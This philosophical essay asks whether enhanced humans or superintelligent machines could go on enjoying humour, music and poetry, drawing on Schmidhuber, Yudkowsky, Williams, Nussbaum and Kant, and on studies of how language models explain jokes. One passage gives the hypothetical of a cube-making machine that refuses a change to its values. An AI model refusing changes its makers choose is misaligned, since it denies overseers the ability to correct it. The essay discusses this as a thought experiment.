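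How much variety music has also depends on the listener. Frank Zappa said that before he got to know jazz it "all sounded like noodles", and that he later learned to tell good noodles from bad ones. Learning gave him more things to enjoy, but it can also make different things seem the same. Mermikides mentions a study of 2,715 hit songs in which 146 used the same four-chord loop and another 186 started that loop on a different chord. A listener who notices this will hear one pattern in about an eighth of the songs. A much better learner would presumably notice many more differences and many more similarities, and we need some way to compare the two.

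### Beauty as a short description

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested measuring what a listener learns from a song. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) treats the mind as a compressor, which finds patterns in data and uses them to store the data in fewer bits. For example, "01" repeated a million times takes two million bits, but the instruction to print "01" a million times is very short. A good predictor can also compress data by giving short codes to events it expects and longer codes to those it doesn't.

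On this theory, the most beautiful of several comparable things is the one with the shortest description, given what the observer already knows. Someone who remembers faces by how they differ from an average face needs few bits to store a face close to the average. A symmetrical face also takes few bits, because one half predicts the other. Schmidhuber thinks the theory explains why many people prefer faces like their own, which they see every day in the mirror.

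Let L be the number of bits the observer needs to describe something. Its beauty, B, has to go up when L goes down, so the simplest choice is B = −L. (Schmidhuber writes at one point that beauty is proportional to the number of bits, but the rest of his argument requires the opposite.) He then defines interestingness, I, as the rate at which beauty changes over time:

I ~ ∂B/∂t

Schmidhuber thinks we enjoy compression progress, which is the number of bits an observer saves, per second or per hearing, by learning to describe the same thing better. If an observer needed *a* bits to describe some data before learning something and needs *b* bits afterwards, the reward is *a* − *b*.

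Beautiful things can therefore be boring. Someone who sits in a dark room soon predicts everything they see and has nothing left to learn. Random static on a screen is full of surprises in the sense of information theory, since each dot is improbable, but it contains no pattern that would help a viewer learn to predict it better. Schmidhuber overlooked this in 1990, when he designed artificial learners that got a reward for their prediction errors. Such a learner might stare at static for ever. In 1991 he changed the reward to *improvements* in prediction.

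### Two listeners

Suppose Nadia needs 1,000 bits to describe a song when she first hears it. After several hearings she has noticed how the chorus grows out of the verse and needs only 400, so she has saved 600 bits. Omar already knows a lot of similar music and needs 400 bits from the start. If he finds no further pattern, he saves nothing. By Schmidhuber's definition, the song is as beautiful to Omar as it has become to Nadia, but it doesn't interest him.

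Now they listen to a long and complicated string quartet. Nadia needs 5,000 bits and still needs 5,000 after ten hearings, because she can't follow it. Omar starts at 4,500 bits and gets down to 2,000, so he saves 2,500. Because he knows more, he can enjoy the quartet, though he no longer enjoys the song.

A better learner might learn faster, learn more, or both. Suppose Nadia went from 1,000 bits to 700, then 500, then 400. Her rewards were 300, 200 and 100, which add up to 600, the difference between where she started and where she finished. The total would have been the same if she had learned it all at the first hearing. A faster learner would therefore get the same reward in less time, which would make the experience more intense, and would then need another song. A learner who found a pattern Nadia missed and got down to 350 bits would get a larger total, 650. If pleasure really is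 proportional to the bits saved, a superintelligence would get at least as much from a new song as we do, unless it already knew most of the patterns in it. It probably would know them if a human wrote the song, so it would need composers closer to its own level.

Schmidhuber advises choosing a song somewhere between the one you have just heard ten times and a strange one whose rhythm and tonality you can't make sense of. The best point in between depends on the listener, which he thinks is why people who have studied the rules of Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music tend to like it more than others do. Experiments in which listeners preferred moderately predictable music fit his advice fairly well.

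Schmidhuber explains jokes in a similar way. A comedian combines familiar ideas, and the listener notices something they have in common, so the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts would separately. Schmidhuber compares this to learning to juggle, when he saw himself grin idiotically in the mirror each time he kept three balls in the air for longer than before. His daughter later grinned the same way when she first stood up by herself.

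This theory is more hopeful for a highly capable mind than the one in *Inside Jokes*, since a mind could keep finding patterns even if it seldom believed anything false. But it doesn't explain what is special about jokes. People don't laugh at Newton's law of gravity, even though it describes a vast number of falling objects in a few symbols and so saves far more bits than any pun.

### What the theory leaves out

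No general method can find the shortest program that produces a given set of data, so a mind could never have a general way to check that it had found every pattern in its music collection. The digits of π, for example, pass any simple statistical test for randomness, although a short program can produce them all. A piece of music that sounds like noise might also have some hidden order.

This gives a mind a reason to keep looking, but it may not find anything. Even the best possible compressor could shorten fewer than one in 500 strings of a given length by ten bits or more, because there aren't enough short programs for the rest. So nearly all the possible recordings that Mermikides counted contain almost nothing to learn. A fixed collection can also be compressed by only a finite number of bits. To keep enjoying itself in Schmidhuber's way, a mind would eventually need new material with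 new patterns in it.

Many pleasures don't seem to come from learning. Schmidhuber says he isn't trying to explain why a hot bath is pleasant on a cold day, or why someone loves a song that reminds them of their first kiss. He treats these as "external" rewards, which come from outside the learning process. But in art, it's hard to separate these rewards from the pleasure of learning. People who play the same Christmas carols every year presumably enjoy them, even though they aren't discovering a new pattern.

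Discovering a pattern can also be painful. A woman who realises that an affair explains her husband's late meetings, new shirts and second phone has greatly compressed her observations. Perhaps the discovery gives her a small reward that her grief outweighs, but we would need evidence for that. Schmidhuber proposed asking people to rate their enjoyment while they learned to predict a sequence, to test whether enjoyment peaked when they were improving fastest and disappeared when they could predict the sequence perfectly. Until such tests succeed across many kinds of art, it seems safer to treat compression progress as one source of pleasure among several.

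### Fun theory

In *Fun Theory*, a series of online essays from 2008 and 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked a similar question about everything we enjoy. He wanted to know how much fun there is in the universe and whether we will ever run out. He called the set of all activities that aren't boring "fun space". According to an introduction to the series on a discussion site, he was partly responding to critics such as George Orwell, who had complained that authors seem unable to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live, and to opponents of much longer lives, who often predict that we would be bored.

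One of the essays, *Complex Novelty*, begins with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. He used to be passionate about higher mathematics, until software that controls his personality gave him a new vocation at random. Peer isn't bored, but most of us wouldn't want to become him. Yudkowsky thinks good lives need *complex* novelty, which means new challenges that we learn from, and Peer doesn't learn much from carving another table leg.

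An earlier essay, also called *Fun Theory*, uses the example of a Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen anything like it will have to solve some deep problems, and will probably enjoy solving them. Once she has a method that works for all of the cube's arrangements, of which there are about 4.3 × 10¹⁹, she has little left to discover, which is another reason not to measure fun by counting combinations.

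Yudkowsky therefore thinks learning uses up fun. The better someone generalises, the more challenges will seem like versions of ones they have already solved. But a more intelligent mind can also understand insights that others can't. He believes humans have vastly more fun available to them than chimpanzees do, and that this difference is much greater than the difference in brain size. He concludes that a mind may have to keep becoming more intelligent, fast enough to replace the fun that learning uses up.

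Mathematics, at least, won't run out of problems. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. However clever a mind's methods are, they will fail on some programs, so it will sometimes need a new idea. But this doesn't show that it would enjoy looking for one, and there is no similar proof about comedy or poetry.

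Another essay in the series, *Continuous Improvement* (2009), considers how fast a mind would have to grow. We get used to good things, so perhaps life has to keep getting better for us to go on enjoying it. If a one-kilogram mind had to grow by 1 per cent every year, after about 9,500 years it would weigh 10⁴¹ kilograms, roughly as much as all the stars in the Milky Way. If it only had to add one kilogram a year, the same material would last 10⁴¹ years. Whether such a mind would run out of fun within 10,000 years therefore depends largely on whether it needs to grow by a steady percentage or a fixed amount, and there is little evidence about that. People get used to many pleasures, but they don't all become miserable when their lives stop improving.

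Yudkowsky counts boredom among the human traits whose loss could ruin the future, so he doesn't want to solve the problem by removing it. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he argues that boredom is subtler than it looks. As MinibearRex (2013) summarises the essay, we want to get bored with playing the same level of a video game over and over, but not with breathing or thinking. We also don't want a slight change in pixel colour to make the level count as a new game.

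Any efficient mind might have a simpler kind of boredom. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom helps an organism decide when to stop relying on what it knows and look for something better. A diner with this kind of boredom would try ten restaurants for a while and then, once further sampling was unlikely to improve her choice, eat at the best one every night for the rest of her life. Most of us would still want to go somewhere else occasionally, even if we knew the food was slightly worse. An enhanced person who kept only the part of boredom that helps her find better things might also settle on one best song.

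### Novelty and process

Ziesche and Yampolskiy tried to make the idea of fun space more precise. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, define a function with two arguments, a mind *x* and a piece of information *y*, where fun(*x*, *y*) is either true or false. It has two arguments because the same film can be fun for one person and dull for another. For the function to be true, the mind must be able to turn the information into knowledge, and at least one of these conditions must also hold:

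- **Novelty fun:** the mind has never turned this information into knowledge before.
- **Process fun:** the mind enjoys the process of doing so, whether or not the information is new.

A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Euler had process fun when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, which Euclid had proved about 2,000 years earlier. For Ziesche and Yampolskiy, looking at a painting again in a different mood is also process fun.

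They use this distinction to answer the worry that everything would become too easy for an enhanced person. She might lose some of her process fun, such as the fun of crosswords if she could solve them at a glance. But she could live longer, understand more and perhaps have new senses, so she would have access to much more that was new to her.

However, this definition is too broad. It counts anything as fun if a mind can understand it and has never understood it before. Reading a page of an unfamiliar phone directory would qualify, although Ziesche and Yampolskiy say that many new things are boring. A slightly different shade of pixel would also count as new information. An enhanced person would have access to more information than we do, but the definition doesn't show that she would enjoy it.

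They also admit they can't prove that fun space is infinite. There are infinitely many possible pieces of information, but the function might be true for only finitely many of them. Even if it were true for infinitely many, a particular mind might enjoy only a few.

Even an infinite supply of new patterns would not be enough to keep a mind interested. Suppose that by learning new patterns, a mind saves 1,000 bits in its first year, 500 in its second, and 1,000/*n* in year *n*. The total grows without limit, but in the millionth year the mind saves only a thousandth of a bit. By then it would find almost nothing interesting, even though it would always have more to learn.

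Bostrom considers this kind of decline in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would do if technology had solved all their practical problems. He distinguishes feeling bored from having a life that really is boring. Advanced technology could presumably remove the feeling, so he is more concerned with whether enough objectively interesting things would remain. The biggest discoveries may come very early in life. A baby finds out that objects continue to exist when she isn't looking, and that other people have minds. Few adults learn anything so important in a typical year. If a decline in important discoveries made life not worth living, that would already be true for most adults. This is some reassurance about longer lives, though a person of 50 has been through much less of the decline than a person of 50,000 would have.

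### Would an endless life be tedious?

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought we would all eventually have had enough of life. His essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who has taken an elixir and remained 42 for 300 years. Everything that could mean much to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She has become cold and indifferent, and she refuses to take more of the elixir and dies.

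Williams argued that an immortal person faces a dilemma. If her character stays the same, she will eventually run out of things that can interest someone like her. If it changes enough to give her completely new interests, it is unclear why she should look forward to that future, since it would have so little to do with what she cares about now.

A radically enhanced person would be less likely to stay the same, but her character might change gradually, as it does in ordinary life. A girl of ten who loves adventure stories may love *Middlemarch* at forty, and we don't usually think she had no reason to look forward to being forty. At ten she might not see the appeal of *Middlemarch*, but she could want to find out what adults enjoy. It is less clear whether she could look forward in the same way to having the tastes of a mind a million years older.

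John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that not all pleasures wear out. Some are self-exhausting, as when a man who is afraid of heights climbs a mountain just to prove that he can, and might not want to do it again. Others are repeatable, including good meals, sex, and listening to beautiful music. We would tire of these if we did nothing else, but Fischer sees no reason to think we must if we space them out and mix them with other things.

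Fischer's distinction fits jokes and music fairly well. A one-liner is closer to the self-exhausting kind, since people rarely want to hear it every week. Magnus makes a similar point when he says that many people have favourite songs they still enjoy when they replay them, and that a new performer can make an overfamiliar song enjoyable again. The experiments in which people tired of music are not a good test of Fischer's view, because the listeners heard the pieces many times in a short period.

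Mill had also thought that a break could revive the pleasure of a tune. This may be because we partly forget the tune, in which case breaks would do little for a mind with a perfect memory. Or it may be because our appetite for the tune returns. People remember what bread tastes like and still enjoy it when they are hungry. If an appetite for music works like that, a superintelligence could remember every note of a quartet and still look forward to hearing it next year. We don't know how long this could continue, because no human has lived much longer than a century.

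Mill had feared that if reformers gave everyone freedom and comfort, people would stop enjoying life, because struggle and hardship seemed to keep its pleasures fresh. Poetry helped him recover from this worry. In the autumn of 1828 he read Wordsworth, whose poems about mountains and the feelings they inspire gave him a happiness that had "no connexion with struggle or imperfection". He had also believed that his habit of analysing everything had worn away his feelings, but he now decided that it posed no danger to this kind of enjoyment. Mill was describing only himself, and he was still in his early twenties, but his case suggests that some pleasure in art doesn't depend on overcoming a difficulty.

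### Removing the feeling of boredom

Perhaps later minds could stop feeling bored. The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, has predicted that boredom will become "neurochemically impossible". In BLTC's *Superhappiness*, an essay answering objections to this project, he explains that a posthuman could keep a state that did the same job as boredom without being unpleasant. That state would only have to feel less interesting than "spellbound fascination".

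For example, suppose someone's enjoyment runs from −10 to 10. Hearing a joke for the twentieth time scores −2, and hearing a new symphony scores 6. If we add 20 to everything, the old joke scores 18 and the symphony 26. She still prefers the symphony by the same amount and will choose it, but she no longer suffers when she can only hear the joke. Pearce says that people could keep their preference for Beethoven over Brahms in the same way.

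Pearce also suggests amplifying the brain processes that underlie amusement and the experience of beauty. He notes that crude stimulation of one region on the left side of the brain makes everything seem hilarious. He would rather people adjusted how readily they find things funny, so that they could still tell a good joke from a bad one. He also considers the objection that a very happy civilisation might stagnate, content with far less than it could have. He admits this could happen, and suggests making people more curious and keener on novelty as well as happier.

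The rut would be harder to avoid than the arithmetic suggests. If the symphony took a year of study to appreciate, someone whose old joke already scored 18 might not bother. The difference between 18 and 26 would have to motivate her as strongly as the difference between −2 and 6 does now. Williams would also have objected, because he thought a person who isn't bored may have failed to notice how little is going on, as Peer might have with his table legs.

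If a brain implant made someone laugh at a blank wall, she would be enjoying herself, but on Clark's conditions she wouldn't be amused by the wall unless she saw something incongruous in it. Pearce's more careful adjustment avoids this problem because she would still need a joke to laugh.

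## Does art depend on having a human body and a limited life?

Even a mind that never got bored might no longer feel that our poems were about it. People write poems about growing old, being cold or tired, and losing those they love. A mind with no body and no fixed lifespan might understand every word and still not care. Its indifference would have little to do with its ability to predict what comes next, since poems about death don't usually depend on surprise.

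A body and a limited life don't have to go together. An enhanced person could have a human body that never aged, and a company could run a bodiless artificial mind for a year and then delete it. Immanuel Kant thought beauty depends on our being animals. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks much of what we value depends on our having needs and being mortal.

### Kant's spirits

In *Analytic of the Beautiful*, the opening part of his *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, Kant distinguishes three ways in which something can please us. The agreeable pleases the senses, as wine does, and animals without reason can also find things agreeable. The good pleases through reason, so it holds for every rational being. Beauty exists only for beings that are both animal and rational, which excludes purely rational beings such as spirits, a point Kant added in the second edition.

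Kant's reason seems to be that beauty needs both the senses and thought. We must know what a knife is for to call it good, but we don't need any such concept to enjoy flowers, or a pattern of intertwined foliage that represents nothing. We enjoy perceiving the pattern and reflecting on it without settling on what it is. A dog can smell the flower but can't reflect on it in this way, while a spirit could think but would have no sensations to reflect on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that judgement, for Kant, means thinking of a particular thing under something universal, and our senses supply the particular flowers.

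If Kant was right, a pure intellect could know which gardens people call beautiful, and could think it good to plant more of them, without ever finding a garden beautiful. But an enhanced person wouldn't be a pure intellect, because they would still have senses, perhaps better ones. A machine with a camera isn't quite a pure intellect either, although it might feel no pleasure at what it detects.

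Kant also gives us some reason to think that a mind with fewer needs than ours would judge beauty more freely and have better taste. He believed that a judgement of beauty must not depend on wanting the thing to exist. If somebody asks whether a palace is beautiful, it is irrelevant that rulers waste the people's sweat on such things, or that a comfortable hut would do on a desert island. Similarly, a hungry man will enjoy almost any food, so we can't tell whether he has taste until he has eaten.

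### Nussbaum on limits

In "Transcending Humanity", an essay in *Love's Knowledge* (1990), Nussbaum argues by contrast that many human goods consist partly in dealing with limits, so beings without need or death could not have them. Someone who takes a railway up a mountain reaches the top but misses the achievement of climbing it. Similarly, if we became immortal, we might lose some of what we value in our lives.

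Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, quotes a fuller version of Nussbaum's argument from one of her later books. She writes that courage involves "a certain way of acting and reacting in the face of death". Moderation means controlling appetites that could make us ill, and justice and generosity mostly concern things like food that people need to live. If children could survive without parents, relationships would become more "optional" and "playful", as they are among Homer's gods. She concludes that an end to all finitude would "bring about the death of value as we know it".

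In the *Odyssey*, Calypso offers to make Odysseus immortal if he stays with her. According to the Dickinson College Commentaries, he insists on going home to his mortal wife even if the journey brings him more suffering. If Nussbaum is right, his choice needn't be a mistake, because staying would mean giving up a marriage in which he and his wife grow old together.

Aristotle also noticed that courage needs dangers and people to rescue. But he took this as a reason to prefer contemplation, which depends on nobody else, and urged people to become as much like the gods as they could. Malanowski and Baima (2022), in *Human Nature and Aspiring the Divine*, compare this with the modern hope of becoming posthuman. Nussbaum allows only a more limited transcendence, which *Judaism and Theology in Martha Nussbaum's Ethics* (2003) describes as internal and always rooted in human life. She would presumably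 welcome a better ear for music, but would not want people to stop needing each other.

John Martin Fischer, who has also argued that immortality need not be tedious, replies that immortal people could still have something very like courage. They could risk terrible pain, disfigurement or separation from those they love. A marriage could still fail, and the misery might last indefinitely. He also imagines a philosopher asking an immortal colleague how she can have lived so long and published only one paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Fischer doesn't claim to have settled the matter, and he accepts that some of our activities would change. But his examples show that an ageless person would still face most of the limits we face besides death.

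Nussbaum's argument also needs another step before it applies to art. If it works, a being without limits could not *have* certain goods, but it might still enjoy reading about them, much as most people who love the *Iliad* enjoy it without having fought in a battle.

### Fifty springs

A. E. Housman's poem "Loveliest of trees, the cherry now", from *A Shropshire Lad* (1896), depends on life being limited more directly than most poems do. The speaker, who is twenty, sees a cherry tree in blossom and expects to live to seventy ("threescore years and ten"). Because the fifty springs he has left are "little room" for looking at things in bloom, he goes to the woods to see the cherry "hung with snow".

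The poem is partly an argument for going to see the tree now. Housman's first draft lacked the stanza with the subtraction, but it already said that fifty times is not enough. Fifty sounds like a lot of visits to a tree, but the poem makes it seem small.

Suppose Ruth has stopped ageing and can die only in an accident, with a chance of one in a thousand each year. She can expect about a thousand more springs on average. If she lives through the next five hundred, she can still expect about a thousand more, because her risk hasn't changed. Twenty springs will not come again for her either, but losing them doesn't reduce the number she can expect. So although she is mortal, the speaker's subtraction doesn't apply to her.

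Ruth would understand the poem. She can subtract twenty from seventy and see why someone with fifty springs left might hurry. She might also feel sorry for the speaker. But a reader who will age can work out how many springs she has left herself, and go for a walk because of it. Ruth could put off the walk until next year and almost certainly still be alive to take it. The poem would not apply to her own life, and for many readers that is a large part of its force.

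She might also miss a kind of knowledge. The Marginalian (2017) discusses Nussbaum's reading of Proust, whose narrator has reasoned his way to a false view of his own feelings. He discovers his self-deception through the shock of loss and the pain that follows. If people can learn some things about love only in this way, someone who had never lost anything could read every elegy and still not know those things.

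But Ruth will lose things. If a cherry tree lives for seventy years, she can expect to outlive about fourteen of them, one after another. She could do Housman's subtraction for each tree, and for a friend who had chosen to age. Poems about one's own death might mean less to her, but she might need poems about other people's deaths more than we do.

Wallace Stevens's poem "Sunday Morning" (1915) suggests that nothing would seem beautiful to someone who could lose nothing. It imagines a paradise where ripe fruit never falls and contains the line "Death is the mother of beauty". Science Musings (2005) takes the line to mean that we attend to the sweetness of the present only in the face of our own oblivion. Rocknak argues in *Facing Death* that genuine art, as distinct from craft, comes in varying respects from recognising that we will die.

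These claims seem too strong. Small children delight in snow before they know much about death, and it's hard to see what mortality has to do with Kant's foliage. Rocknak could reply that a cheerful dance tune is only craft, or that its composer was indirectly responding to death, but we would need evidence for that. More plausibly, death makes some beautiful things *poignant*. Even a reader who shares the speaker's limits may not be moved. The poet Edith Sitwell asked what the last stanza of Housman's poem adds to our experience and answered, "Nothing."

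Greater control might do more harm than a longer life would. First Things' *Friendship and Tragedy*, a review of Nussbaum's *The Fragility of Goodness*, describes the view that if we controlled everything, we would lose a world that is beautiful partly because it is separate from us and often hostile to our purposes. If Ruth could make the cherry tree flower by pressing a button, she might come to think of it as a kind of lamp. She could still choose to wait for spring, but the wait would be more like a game because she could end it at any time.

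### Metaphor, metre and movement

Housman's speaker also relies on having a body. "Little room" treats time as a space too small to move in, and "snow" works best for someone who has seen snow and blossom. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued that we understand many abstract things through physical experience. We say that prices rise, perhaps because we have all seen a pile get higher as somebody adds to it. We also call friendly people warm, perhaps because our parents held us when we were babies.

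Everyday language contains many such metaphors, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Lawrence Williams and John Bargh (2008) reported that people who had briefly held a cup of hot coffee judged a stranger to be warmer in character than people who had held iced coffee did. Christopher Chabris and colleagues (2019) repeated the work with larger samples and found no such effect. Even if bodily experience gave us these metaphors, we may no longer need the experience to understand them.

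Blind people provide a better test of what someone can understand without the relevant sense. Marina Bedny and colleagues (2019) asked sighted people and people blind from birth to judge how similar verbs were in meaning, including verbs of seeing, such as "peek" and "stare", and verbs of light, such as "sparkle". The two groups gave very similar answers. So a mind that had never seen snow could probably learn from language much of what Housman meant. But the study tested understanding rather than enjoyment, and the blind participants had bodies and all their other senses.

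The evidence for rhythm is stronger. Jessica Phillips-Silver and Laurel Trainor (2005) played seven-month-old babies a drum rhythm with no accented beats, and bounced some of them on every second beat and others on every third. Afterwards the babies preferred a version of the rhythm whose accents matched how they had been bounced. Babies who had only watched an adult bounce showed no preference. So the way we move can affect how we hear a rhythm, even before we have any musical training.

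Metre may also be connected to breathing. When Dirk Cysarz and colleagues (2004) had twenty volunteers recite verse in hexameter, the metre of Homer, their heart rhythms synchronised with their breathing more closely than when they breathed normally. This doesn't show that people enjoy hexameter because of its effect on their hearts. Still, anyone who reads Housman aloud has to make each stress with their own breath, and can feel "Loveliest" break the pattern by starting on a stressed syllable. A mind without a body could mark every stress correctly and notice the same exception, but it couldn't time its breath to the line or tap a foot to it.

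### Imagining other people's limits

We don't have to share somebody's situation to be moved by it. Housman was thirty-six when he wrote the poem, so by his speaker's reckoning he had only thirty-four springs left. In *The Trojan Women*, Euripides asked an Athenian audience to pity the women of an enemy city. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Nussbaum counts him among those who put their hopes in compassion, though she warns that compassion tends towards "self-serving narrowness". His Trojans speak Greek and pray to Greek gods, which presumably made them easier for Athenians to pity. An Athenian and a Trojan also differ far less than Housman and a mind that could live for a billion years.

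An enhanced person could draw on her memories. If Ruth stopped ageing at forty, she once had a limited number of years left and may remember what it was like to count them. A machine that had never aged would have to imagine this, or live through a simulated limited life without knowing that it could leave. The simulation would work only if it felt the same from the inside as a real life. The New Atlantis quotes the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, who describes posthuman thinking as assuming "no essential difference" between bodies and computer simulations. The simulated life doesn't depend on such a broad assumption, because people already grieve in dreams over deaths that never happened. But the mind would have to be willing to suffer real grief for the sake of a poem, and it might reasonably refuse.

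A superintelligence might not need to simulate anything, because even its energy and time would be finite, and it would have to give up some projects for others. Other minds might reject it, deceive it or die. Blackford (2004), in *We Can Flourish as More than Human*, makes a similar point about enhanced people, who would still be somewhere between animals and any imagined gods, however much they improved themselves. He accepts that Nussbaum may be right about godlike beings, and that we wouldn't prefer a life without hunger to one with both hunger and food. But people with greater abilities would need harder projects, and could fail at them. Their art could be about those failures, though we might not understand it.

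An ageless person with a body might also find subjects that we don't live long enough to reach. *Death Part II The Significance of Our Deaths* describes humans as "the linguistic animal", which invents its own means of expression and could keep discovering new ways of being an animal indefinitely. If so, a person could have the animal side that Kant thought beauty required and still live longer than seventy years.

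### Which arts would suffer most?

Ruth's agelessness mainly threatens art in which the audience's own ageing matters, such as Housman's poem and the many love poems that urge a woman to hurry before her looks fade. Much tragedy would survive, because Ruth could still be betrayed or lose a child. So would most comedies about jealousy, vanity and misunderstanding, which depend more on relationships than on mortality.

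A mind without a body would lose different things. It would have no legs to help it sense the effort in a dancer's leap, and it might find dance music less compelling if it felt no urge to move. A large share of human jokes are about sex, flatulence, hangovers and falling over, and it might understand every one of them without finding them very funny.

It is less clear whether abstract music depends on having a body or a limited life. A fugue tells no story about ageing, and a listener can follow how its melodies fit together while sitting still. But a fugue has a beat, and the experiment with the babies suggests that a listener who had never moved might hear the beat differently.

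Mathematical beauty seems the least likely to depend on having a body. Semir Zeki and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of fifteen mathematicians and asked them to rate the beauty of sixty formulae. The more beautiful a mathematician found a formula, the more activity there was in a part of the brain that earlier studies had linked to beauty in music and painting. This suggests that the pleasure is of a similar kind, but the study can't show whether a mind without a body would feel it. An elegant proof may please mathematicians through brain processes that evolved for food and company. Later in the *Critique*, Kant said that we should call the properties of geometrical figures a kind of perfection rather than beauty. If he was right, even a spirit might be able to appreciate them.

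## Would an artificial mind enjoy anything of the kind?

Unlike an enhanced person, a machine starts with whatever its makers put into it, on purpose or by accident. So even if a superintelligence could enjoy jokes and poems, one built by present methods might never do so.

The best evidence about present methods comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company first trains a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it written by people, and then reinforces the kinds of answer the company wants. Neither step requires anyone to decide whether the model should find anything funny.

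### Curiosity as a calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence probably wouldn't share our pleasures. Their main example, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is curiosity. Someone who notices an odd patch of ground may dig there just to find out what is underneath, and occasionally she will find treasure. It might seem that a mind without curiosity would never dig.

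But it could dig because it expects the gain to exceed the effort. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand of finding treasure worth £10,000. Looking is worth £10 on average, so digging is worthwhile if it takes only £3 worth of effort. In general, the value of information is how much better you can expect to do by choosing after you learn it than by choosing now. A mind could act on this calculation without caring what was in the ground.

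Curiosity often proves useful in ways nobody could have calculated, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could take that into account too. It could estimate from past discoveries how often strange things turn out to matter, and adopt a policy such as always investigating a squawk from the bathroom but digging up odd patches only when that takes little effort. It might do better than we do, since people were long satisfied that an angry Thor threw the lightning, and many students now find the true explanation boring.

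An artificial mind that lacked enjoyment would have no reason to add it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a drug that would make you feel delighted whenever you opened a car door. You already open car doors when you want to get in, and the drug might leave you opening and closing them without going anywhere. The argument that delight is worth having anyway would only persuade someone who already wants to feel it. A machine that wanted only to make titanium cubes could correctly predict that it would love being happy and would never want to change back, but it would still refuse the change because it would make fewer cubes.

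Yudkowsky and Soares think humour is even less likely than curiosity to appear in an artificial mind. Any capable mind has to gather information somehow, so we at least know what curiosity is for. Scientists still disagree about what humour is for, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe its role in human prehistory was very specific and depended on many accidents.

They accept that designers who knew how could give a machine a sense of humour, but think companies racing to build more capable systems are unlikely to do so by luck. They also allow that language models may come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as people did, and that an AI might have something distantly like humour that made no sense to us.

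The argument seems right about a mind that starts without the feeling. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a mind with a drive like curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation. The titanium cube example counts against this claim, because if the cube-maker won't give up cubes for happiness, a mind that loves discovery for its own sake shouldn't give up that love for efficiency. They make an exception for minds that prefer to do the work in an emotional way. A great deal therefore depends on what a mind starts with, and training might give it something like a sense of humour from the beginning.

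### A reward for catching mistakes

*Inside Jokes* proposes that mirth is our reward for catching false beliefs. If so, perhaps any mind that has to think quickly would need a similar reward.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a mind can calculate when to check its beliefs. Suppose a belief has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and acting on it would waste an hour if it is. The expected loss is 72 seconds, so a ten-second check is worthwhile. But if working that out takes two minutes, the mind would do better to skip the calculation. Since it can't calculate this for every belief, it needs some quick, automatic signal that something doesn't fit.

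But the signal needn't be pleasant. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that pain probably began as something like a thermostat, a reflex that pulled a limb away from whatever was damaging it.

The word "reward" is misleading when applied to training AI models, because the reward is only a number that the training software uses to adjust the model, much like the one Schmidhuber gave his artificial learners. When a model works through a puzzle at length and gets the right answer, the software strengthens whatever led to it. A model that often succeeded by noticing its own mistakes would get better at noticing them. It might even come to look for them for their own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that rewards for exploring could leave an AI with instincts and desires about exploring. That would be closer to mirth, but a system can pursue something without pleasure, as the chess program Stockfish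 presumably does when it plays better than the best humans.

Some evidence suggests that training in reasoning helps models understand jokes. In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave models written descriptions of about 300 cartoons, with their captions, and asked them to explain the jokes. In one cartoon, a politician tells a crowd of woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." A full explanation has to mention both that people call politicians weasels and that a weasel is an animal.

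GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, marked the explanations against 499 points of this kind. OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5 per cent of them, and several other models about 80 per cent. On the hundred points that models missed most often, o3 managed about 60 per cent. No model explained why an elf at a laptop would be upset by a message from Santa that goes "way, way beyond jolly". (Santa is making advances to an employee.)

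The marking was slightly generous, since GPT-4o passed about 15 per cent of the answers that human experts failed. Narad and colleagues give no score for people, so we can't compare the models with an ordinary reader. Companies have since released much stronger models, which would probably score higher.

The Chinese company DeepSeek taught a model called R1-Zero to reason using only mathematical and scientific problems, but it explained the jokes better than the model it started from. A version of another model, Phi-4, also did better than the original after extra training in maths and code. We would expect this if getting a joke means finding a false assumption and dropping it, since hard maths problems often require the same thing. But these results are evidence only about the skill of explaining jokes, and we have no sign that R1-Zero enjoyed them.

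### Learning taste from human writing

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind that begins without our feelings, but language models are trained on human writing, including jokes, film reviews and love letters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a "constitution" that describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage in which the company says it expects Claude's reasoning to "draw on human concepts by default" because of all the human text in its training. A model that absorbed our concepts might also absorb our tastes. We can test part of this by comparing what models and people call funny.

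The *New Yorker* runs a weekly contest in which readers suggest captions for a cartoon and vote on them. Earlier researchers had given models pairs of captions, one ranked near the top and one about a thousand places lower. Versions of GPT-4 picked the more popular caption about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

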